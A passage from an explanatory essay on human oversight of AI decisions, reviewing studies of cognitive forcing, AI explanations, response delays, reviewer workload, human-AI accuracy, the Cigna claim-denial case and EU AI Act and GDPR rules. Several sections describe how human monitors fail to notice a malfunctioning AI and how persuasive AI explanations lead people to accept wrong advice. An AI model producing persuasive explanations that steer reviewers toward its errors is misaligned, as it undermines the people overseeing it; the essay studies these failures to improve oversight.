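Asking for a person's own answer before showing the machine's is a form of cognitive forcing, a procedure that makes people think before they accept advice. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to medicine and aviation, where professionals use checklists or have to name an alternative diagnosis before settling on one. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues applied it to AI advice by making participants answer first, wait for the advice, or click to see it. These steps reduced over-reliance compared with showing people the advice and an explanation, but people tended to dislike the versions that worked best. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most.

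Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues reported a less encouraging trial in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (November 2026). Thirty doctors and 18 final-year medical students judged whether recorded heart sounds were normal. Half saw the AI's answer before they listened. The other half listened, recorded their own answer, then saw the AI's and could revise theirs.

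The researchers told everyone that the AI had been 96% accurate in testing, then made it fail. It was right on 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none in the last block. In that block, the picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something had broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Answering before seeing the AI's answer made no difference overall, but in the last block people who did so were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for people who saw the AI's answer first. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had got worse, and only 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

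The 52% and 65% come from groups of only 24. Based on the spread of individual scores, the gap has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so answering first may not have done any harm. But the result almost rules out a substantial benefit in the block where people most needed one.

The first answers themselves did not get worse as the AI failed. People recorded a correct diagnosis and then gave it up. This can be a reasonable response to what they had been told. Suppose a doctor expects to be right 80% of the time and believes the AI is right 96% of the time, with unrelated errors. When they disagree, the chance that the AI is right is

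(0.96 × 0.2) / (0.96 × 0.2 + 0.04 × 0.8) ≈ 86%

The doctor should therefore switch. If the AI's true accuracy has dropped to 60%, the same calculation gives 27%, and the doctor should keep their own diagnosis. Answering first gives people something to compare with the machine's answer, but it doesn't tell them which to believe. In the trial, people's confidence in their own diagnoses fell sooner than their trust in the AI, which suggests that many took the disagreements as evidence against themselves.

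Participants had no time limit and could replay each recording as often as they liked, so haste can't explain the failure. The trial covered one narrow skill and an unusually abrupt breakdown, and doctors with a patient in front of them would have other evidence. Still, a hospital that introduces this procedure needs a way to tell its doctors when the AI's accuracy has changed.

### Explanations

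An explanation could help people catch a machine's errors by exposing its bad reasons, but it could also persuade them to accept those errors. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) examines this in a real competition for ideas to improve access to health care. The 228 evaluators made 3,002 decisions on whether to pass or reject 48 proposals. They worked without AI, with recommendations from the AI model GPT-4, or with both recommendations and written reasons from it.

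People made better decisions with either kind of AI help than they did alone, as judged against later expert assessments. Written reasons led people to follow the advice more often but did not further improve their decisions. *The Narrative AI Advantage* (2025), an earlier account of the experiment, reports that when the AI rejected a proposal on subjective grounds, evaluators followed it 12 percentage points more often if it gave reasons. The reasons made no significant difference on factual criteria, which evaluators could check against the application. Experts and non-experts responded alike.

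Agreement on a matter of opinion is not necessarily a mistake, but Lane and colleagues also found signs that the explanations led people to reject more of the unusual proposals with high potential. A reviewer working through a large pile may accept a fluent reason because finding a counterargument takes longer.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 online participants to predict whether students would pass a course or whether people earned more than a certain income. The correct answers were already known. Everyone saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive explanation.

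None of the explanations changed accuracy significantly. People followed the AI more often when it gave a neutral explanation, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. For example, if an AI is right 70% of the time, and an explanation makes people follow four more of every 100 right predictions and ten more of every 100 wrong ones, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

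The explanations also took time to read. They appeared word by word, and the researchers started timing only once the text was complete, so the response times leave out most of the reading. Even with that reading left out, people took longer to decide after the most persuasive explanations. An explanation can therefore take up part of a short review without making it more accurate.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports a more hopeful result, that explanations about fairness made people's parole decisions fairer. The researchers simulated the AI's recommendations and explanations so they could control the bias in each case. A real system may lack information about which way its advice is biased, so its explanations may be less useful.

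An explanation probably helps only if it makes an error quicker to find. A battle manager with ten seconds can't check a claim like "This weapon offers the best balance of range and availability." "Infrared sensor; forecast at target: heavy cloud" shows at once that the sensor may not see the target. But the designer has to know which facts tend to matter, and a display designed to show cloud cover won't show that there is a school at the target.

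### Slower answers

Baker and colleagues' drone experiment suggested that a slower AI might give people time to form their own view. But studies of chatbots suggest that people may simply think an answer is better when it takes longer.

Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, gave 240 people writing and advice tasks with a chatbot that began each answer after 2, 9 or 20 seconds. The delay did not noticeably change how people used the chatbot, including how often they sent new requests or copied its text. But people who waited two seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than people who waited longer did. Many of those who waited longer took the delay as a sign that the AI was deliberating, though the software was just holding back the answer.

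The way text appears can affect how people judge it more than the wait does. *Worth the Wait* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) used data from a French government website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous chatbots. When someone asked a question that a model had answered before, the site randomly either wrote a new answer, which appeared gradually, or showed a stored one all at once. Many texts appeared both ways. Excluding ties, a text won 57% of its votes when it appeared gradually and 29% when it appeared all at once. Voters also called the same text superficial or incorrect more often when it appeared all at once.

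Delays caused by busy servers produced no detectable increase in votes. Each doubling of the wait made visitors 1.3 percentage points less likely to ask a second question. A follow-up question is only a rough sign of scrutiny, but the drop is evidence against the idea that waiting by itself makes people more inquisitive.

Neither study measured whether people caught more errors. A delay is more likely to help when people can already see the case and have something to do, as in the drone experiment. A reviewer who spends 20 seconds looking at a blank screen loses that time and may trust the answer more because of the wait.

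### Designing the reviewer's job

An organisation can also change what it asks the checker to do. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, ran four workshops in which psychologists and computer scientists oversaw an AI that graded student tests. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or just under 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about looking for the AI's typical mistakes or concentrating on borderline grades.

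They also wanted to have clear responsibilities, see how the AI reached its grades, and have colleagues to consult. The workshops recorded preferences but didn't measure how many wrong grades each approach caught. But picking out the 20 most doubtful answers does give a reviewer a minute for each, though a wrong grade that the AI was confident about may not be among them.

**Planted errors.** *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) proposes that organisations that plant errors to test their reviewers should also set thresholds at which the machine must hand over the decision. But the heart-sound trial suggests that reviewers who catch scattered errors may still not notice that the machine has broken down.

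The organisation can check whether the machine is working properly by testing it on cases with known answers. An AI that is 96% accurate will get four or more cases wrong in a test of ten only about once in 2,300 tests. In the second block of the heart-sound trial, the AI got four out of ten wrong. A hospital that ran ten known recordings through it each morning would have had strong evidence of a fault that most participants never noticed, without taking any of the doctors' time. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than a hurried doctor to detect such malfunctions.

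**Rotation and session limits.** European aviation rules normally let baggage screeners examine X-ray images for no more than 20 minutes at a stretch. Such limits are plausible, but there is less evidence than one might expect that they prevent misses. In a British trial of 1.2 million women, Taylor-Phillips and colleagues (2016) tested a related remedy in breast screening, where two people read each batch of scans. The second reader used either the same order as the first or the reverse order, which was meant to make the two readers' lapses late in a batch fall on different scans. Detection rates were nearly identical, at 0.87% and 0.88%.

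Expert readers may not have tired much within a batch, or changing the order may not have helped, so the trial doesn't show that people can review all day without a break. It suggests that an organisation should measure how its reviewers' catch rate changes over a shift before deciding how often to rotate them.

**Practice without the machine.** Bainbridge's warning about fading skills has some support from medicine. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

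This was an observational study, so something else that changed between the two periods, such as the doctors' workload, could explain some of the fall. Patients also aren't necessarily worse off overall. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* cites an analysis of 43 trials in which colonoscopies with AI revealed more polyps than those without it. Suppose AI raises the detection rate by eight percentage points when it is on, and using it lowers doctors' rate by six points when it is off. A clinic then finds more adenomas overall if it uses AI in more than 43% of examinations. But doctors whose skill has faded may also be less likely to spot what the AI misses when it is on.

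Regular work without AI might preserve the skill, but it would deny some patients the benefit of the machine. Doctors could instead make their own assessment first and then turn the AI on. Schlicker and colleagues suggest this may help preserve diagnostic skills, even though it didn't improve accuracy in their trial. But it would lengthen every examination. Practising on old cases with known outcomes avoids this delay, because reviewers can do it when no patient is waiting. Their scores would also show whether their skills were fading, although nobody has yet established how much practice would prevent this.

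## When is a decision better made without a person in it?

Better displays and procedures can improve a person's check, but some decisions are better made without a human check. One example is a fighter jet that automatically pulls up before it hits a hill. Another may be Claude Code's automated check, which caught far more dangerous commands than human testers did. When there is time to include a person, the case for doing so depends on whether they make the decision more accurate or there is another good reason to have them.

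### Does adding a person improve accuracy?

The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. The paper expressed every difference in standard deviations (Hedges' g) so that results from such different tasks could be compared.

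People with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64. But they did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). On average, then, AI helped people, but picking the stronger partner and leaving out the other would have worked better still. The average hides large differences:

| Type of experiment | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
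|---|---|
| People were better than the AI | +0.46 |
| The AI was better than people | −0.54 |
| Choosing between set options | −0.27 |
| Creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19 (could be chance) |

In one set of experiments, an AI was right 73% of the time on each of two tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, and people with the AI reached 69%, four percentage points below the AI alone. When classifying photographs of birds, people alone scored 81% and people with the AI scored 90%, better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine.

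In over 95% of the combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision. The result is therefore evidence against giving people the last word on everything, but not against sending them selected cases. Only three experiments divided the work between the person and the AI beforehand, and their average gain of 0.22 could be due to chance.

The AI in these experiments is also more than three years old. Models have since overtaken people at many more tasks, so giving a person the final say probably lowers accuracy on those tasks too. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that a mid-2026 model gained almost nothing from human help with fact-checking, which fits that expectation.

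Newer evidence from medicine is more favourable to people. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses of about 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined doctors' and AI models' diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI alone, because the two made different mistakes. The Swedish breast-screening trial also found that radiologists with AI did at least as well as two radiologists. But the trial had no AI-only group, so it can't show whether the remaining radiologist improved on the AI alone.

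### The condition for a joint gain

A person can improve on a machine only by knowing or noticing something it misses, and by recognising when that matters. Suppose the machine is right in a share m of cases. The person corrects a share q of its errors but also overturns a share f of its right answers. Adding the person raises accuracy if

(1 − m) × q > m × f

A reviewer whose skill stays the same can go from improving accuracy to reducing it as the machine gets better. If the machine is right 90% of the time, a person who corrects half its errors adds five percentage points, but overturning one in 18 of its right answers would cancel that gain. If the machine is right 99% of the time, overturning about one in 200 would cancel the gain from correcting half its errors.

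In-Mind's *Human oversight of AI* describes a hypothetical hospital where the AI is right in 90% of cases and doctors in 80%. By the same calculation as for the heart-sound trial, the AI is right in 69% of their disagreements, so the doctors can beat it only if they resolve more than 69% of those disagreements correctly.

The inequality treats all mistakes as equally serious. If a machine's error does c times as much harm as needlessly overturning a right answer, the left side should be multiplied by c. A person who stops ten harmless deletions for every disastrous one lowers overall accuracy but may still be worth having.

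People can learn when to trust a machine only if they find out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) reviews the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten included conditions in which participants received the correct answers as they went along. The typical experiment had no practice round and just 30 questions.

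With such feedback, people and AI together did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone (0.12), and without it slightly worse (−0.17), though neither figure differs reliably from zero. The gap was wider when the AI explained its answers, with 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help mainly when people can learn which ones to believe.

The difference is between separate studies, none of which varied the feedback itself, so something else about them could explain it. Still, there is some reason to think that the 2024 average understates how well experienced reviewers perform. There is less reason to think so for reviewers who approve hundreds of cases and never learn the outcomes.

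### When the person and the machine know the same things

A second opinion is most valuable when it rests on separate evidence. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If one of them flags a patient, the chance of disease is only 6.5%. If both do, on separate evidence, it rises to 83.1%. But if both react to the same shadow on the same X-ray, the chance stays at 6.5%.

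People often treat such repeated evidence as confirmation, a mistake called correlation neglect. Amin and colleagues model its effect by supposing that a person and an AI each estimate something from a set of clues. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. The person sees the AI's estimate and combines it with their own as if no clues were shared. Their average squared error is then

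1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A

Here P is the information in background knowledge, H is the information in the person's clues, and A is the information in the AI's clues. The first term is what the error would be if every clue were separate, and the second is the error added by overlap. The person alone has an error of 1/(P + H), and the AI alone has an error of 1/(P + A).

Suppose a doctor has 50 equally useful clues about how a patient will respond to a drug, plus background knowledge worth another 50. The doctor already has 60% of the AI's clues. Setting the doctor's error without AI at 100 gives:

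| AI's clues | AI alone | Doctor with AI, counting shared clues twice | Doctor with AI, allowing for the overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 167 | 101 | 98 |
| 50 | 100 | 93 | 89 |
| 70 | 83 | 88 | 82 |

The weak AI makes the doctor slightly worse because it adds only four new clues and repeats six. With 50 clues, the AI is as good as the doctor, and together they do better than either alone. With 70, the AI does better without the doctor, who would add only eight new clues and cause 42 others to be counted twice.

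In general, when the overlap is below half, any AI helps a person who makes this double-counting mistake. Above half, the AI helps only if it is good enough to outweigh the mistake. In this example, if the overlap is above 75%, the combination is never the best choice, and the decision should go to whichever partner is better alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that full automation eventually becomes the better choice if AI keeps improving and people keep using it in the same way. This holds only if the person's clues partly overlap with the AI's. If they are entirely separate, including the person is always better under the formula. A person who allows for the overlap also never makes the estimate worse, as the last column shows. The model is theoretical and includes no measurements of real overlap, so it can't be used to tell which jobs are better done without a person.

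A hurried review adds little because a reviewer who reads only the machine's summary has no information the machine lacks, and can at best match it. To improve on the machine's decision, the reviewer needs time to examine the patient, call the customer or look at a newer satellite image.

### Reasons that don't depend on accuracy

Even when a machine is more accurate, people may want a human decision for other reasons. A second of approval serves those reasons poorly.

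Accountability means that someone has to explain a decision and face the consequences if it was careless. That gives them a reason to take care, but only if they can affect the outcome. Someone who approved a case in a second can't explain the decision, but the manager who set that pace can at least explain the pace. An organisation can hold that manager responsible without employing anyone to click "approve".

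**Contestability** means that a person affected by a decision can challenge it and get it changed. This requires a reviewer with time and authority, but mainly for the cases that people challenge. Suppose software refuses 10,000 applications and 2% of the applicants appeal. Reviewing each appeal for half an hour would take 100 hours. Reviewing all 10,000 refusals in the same time would allow 36 seconds for each. Many people with a good case never appeal, so the organisation also has to check some refusals that nobody challenged.

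**Legitimacy** concerns whether people accept that a decision was made properly. In-Mind reports strong evidence that people are more comfortable with AI when a human is involved. They assume that the human can consider their circumstances, explain the result or change it. If the human can do none of these, their approval makes the system look more trustworthy without improving it, and it reassures people only as long as they don't know how brief the review was.

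**Protection against shared errors** matters because every copy of a program makes the same mistake. Suppose ten employers each wrongly reject a good applicant 10% of the time. If ten people make separate mistakes, the chance that all ten reject the same applicant is one in ten billion. If all ten use the same software, it is one in ten. Adding a reviewer at each employer who overturns 5% of wrong rejections lowers that only to

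0.1 × 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 6%

If reviewers overturned 80% and judged independently, the probability would be about one in 100 million. Real recruiters share some prejudices, so the true figures would be less extreme. But the protection comes from reviewers' separate judgement, and a reviewer who approves quickly uses hardly any.

An organisation that can't review decisions properly is therefore usually better off automating openly, with limits on what the machine may do, random audits and appeals to someone who has time to consider them. People who believe that a human must make some decisions, such as whether to kill someone, will object however accurate the machine is. Their objection applies equally to a 20-second approval. A military can also make fewer such decisions, so the argument that war moves too fast for human judgement doesn't answer their objection.

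### Blame without control

A hurried approval does reliably put someone's name on the record. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the human nearest an automated system absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation that designed it. A plausible example is the Patriot officer whom an Army board wanted to reprimand after the Army had trained crews to trust the machine.

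The charge doesn't excuse reviewers who have more control than they use, like the officer who spent 20 seconds on each Lavender target and could apparently have taken longer. A fair test is whether a competent person could have caught the error with the time, information and authority the reviewer had. If not, whoever set those conditions is responsible.

Formal authority may not be enough either. McClune (2026) argues in *AI's human in the loop means you* that the EU requires someone who can override an AI system, while workplaces penalise that person. It is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how often this happens, but the incentive not to override is easy to see wherever managers count cases per hour.

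### The 1.2-second review at Cigna

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported that the US health insurer Cigna had a system called PXDX that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file. "We literally click and submit," one former Cigna doctor said. Doctors used it to deny more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to Becker's summary, *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

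Public Citizen's *Pro Publica reports that health insurer Cigna doctors denied 300,000 claims* quotes a passage about one medical director who denied roughly 60,000 claims in a month. Reviewing that many claims would take 20 hours at 1.2 seconds each, but about two and a half years of full-time work at five minutes each.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it created the system to speed up payment for certain routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the correct diagnosis codes. It also said it was "incorrect" to describe the system as letting doctors reject claims without examining them, according to a copy of the article by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong.

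The 1.2-second average alone can't settle that dispute. Doctors signed off claims in batches, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a particular claim. It also doesn't show how many denials were wrong. Cigna had adopted its review system more than a decade earlier, so the technology wasn't new. But 1.2 seconds is too short to read a medical file, so if the figure is right, most of these denials can't have involved a doctor's judgement of the individual patient.

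Cigna's defence is a good argument for automating approvals. An insurer loses a little money when software wrongly approves a routine screening, but a wrong denial leaves the patient with an unexpected bill, and the patient may not appeal. An insurer could therefore let software approve claims on its own and have its doctors review the possible denials.

Patients sued Cigna in federal court in July 2023, alleging that it had broken a California requirement to examine claims individually. Hilton, in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, reports that the judge later rejected some of the patients' legal claims but let them amend their complaint. The case had not reached trial by 24 August 2026, when a joint filing in *Kisting Leung et al v. Cigna Corp* (2026) showed that the two sides were still gathering evidence. Cigna had produced nearly 2.1 million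 pages of documents, and the parties had agreed to share witness interviews with a second class action in Connecticut.

Some states have acted without waiting for the courts. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed doctor or other qualified health professional to deny care as medically unnecessary, and bars AI from doing so. The insurance broker NFP describes similar proposals in other states. The California law doesn't set a minimum time for the decision, and a doctor already signed each of Cigna's denials.

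### What the EU's AI Act requires

European law says more about what a reviewer must be able to do. Article 14 of the AI Act covers high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. It requires their makers to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the people in charge of oversight must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to:

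- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the system's output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely.

*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) suggests that the Act is the first EU law to name a cognitive bias. The paper identifies two main problems with the duty to make reviewers aware of that bias. The duty falls on the company that provides the system, although the organisation that uses the system causes much of the bias through the workload and incentives it sets. The duty is also hard to enforce, because proving that a reviewer relied on the machine too much usually requires knowing the right decision, and for many decisions nobody knows it.

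Knowing that the AI could be wrong does little to stop people from following its errors. In several of the experiments described earlier, people still followed many of them after researchers had warned them.

The EU AI Act requires organisations that use a high-risk system to assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the Act doesn't clearly require these organisations to adopt the oversight measures the provider specifies. They also argue that Article 14 assumes people can follow a system's behaviour in real time and reverse it, which may be impossible with fast AI agents.

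None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them, as the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) announced in June. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The delay became law on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The same law weakened a duty on staff training, so organisations now have to support their staff's understanding of AI rather than ensure that it is sufficient.

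### What counts as "meaningful" involvement

An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), already applies to some rubber stamps. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly serious effects. Under guidance from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule by having an employee approve whatever the software decides. The human involvement must be meaningful, and the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision.

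Courts have taken a similar view. In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts after software flagged possible fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found that their involvement was not much more than symbolic. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA, that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant a loan. The process can therefore still fall under Article 22 of the GDPR when a bank employee makes the formal decision.

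In these rulings, courts considered what the person contributed, not just whether they formally approved the decision. That makes the rulings more useful against rubber-stamping than a rule that only requires someone to sign. But courts apply them case by case, usually after the harm has occurred. The GDPR may also change, because the EU was still negotiating amendments to it when the AI Act's delay took effect.

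Neither Article 14 nor these two rulings sets a minimum review time or a maximum caseload. Article 14's only numerical requirement is that, for certain systems that identify people from biometric data such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. That rule has exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

As with air strikes, a limit on caseload would be a better standard than a minimum time per case. Regulators could require each organisation to show that its reviewers have enough hours for their cases, which Cigna could not have shown for its medical director. They could also require each organisation to report how many planted errors its reviewers catch.
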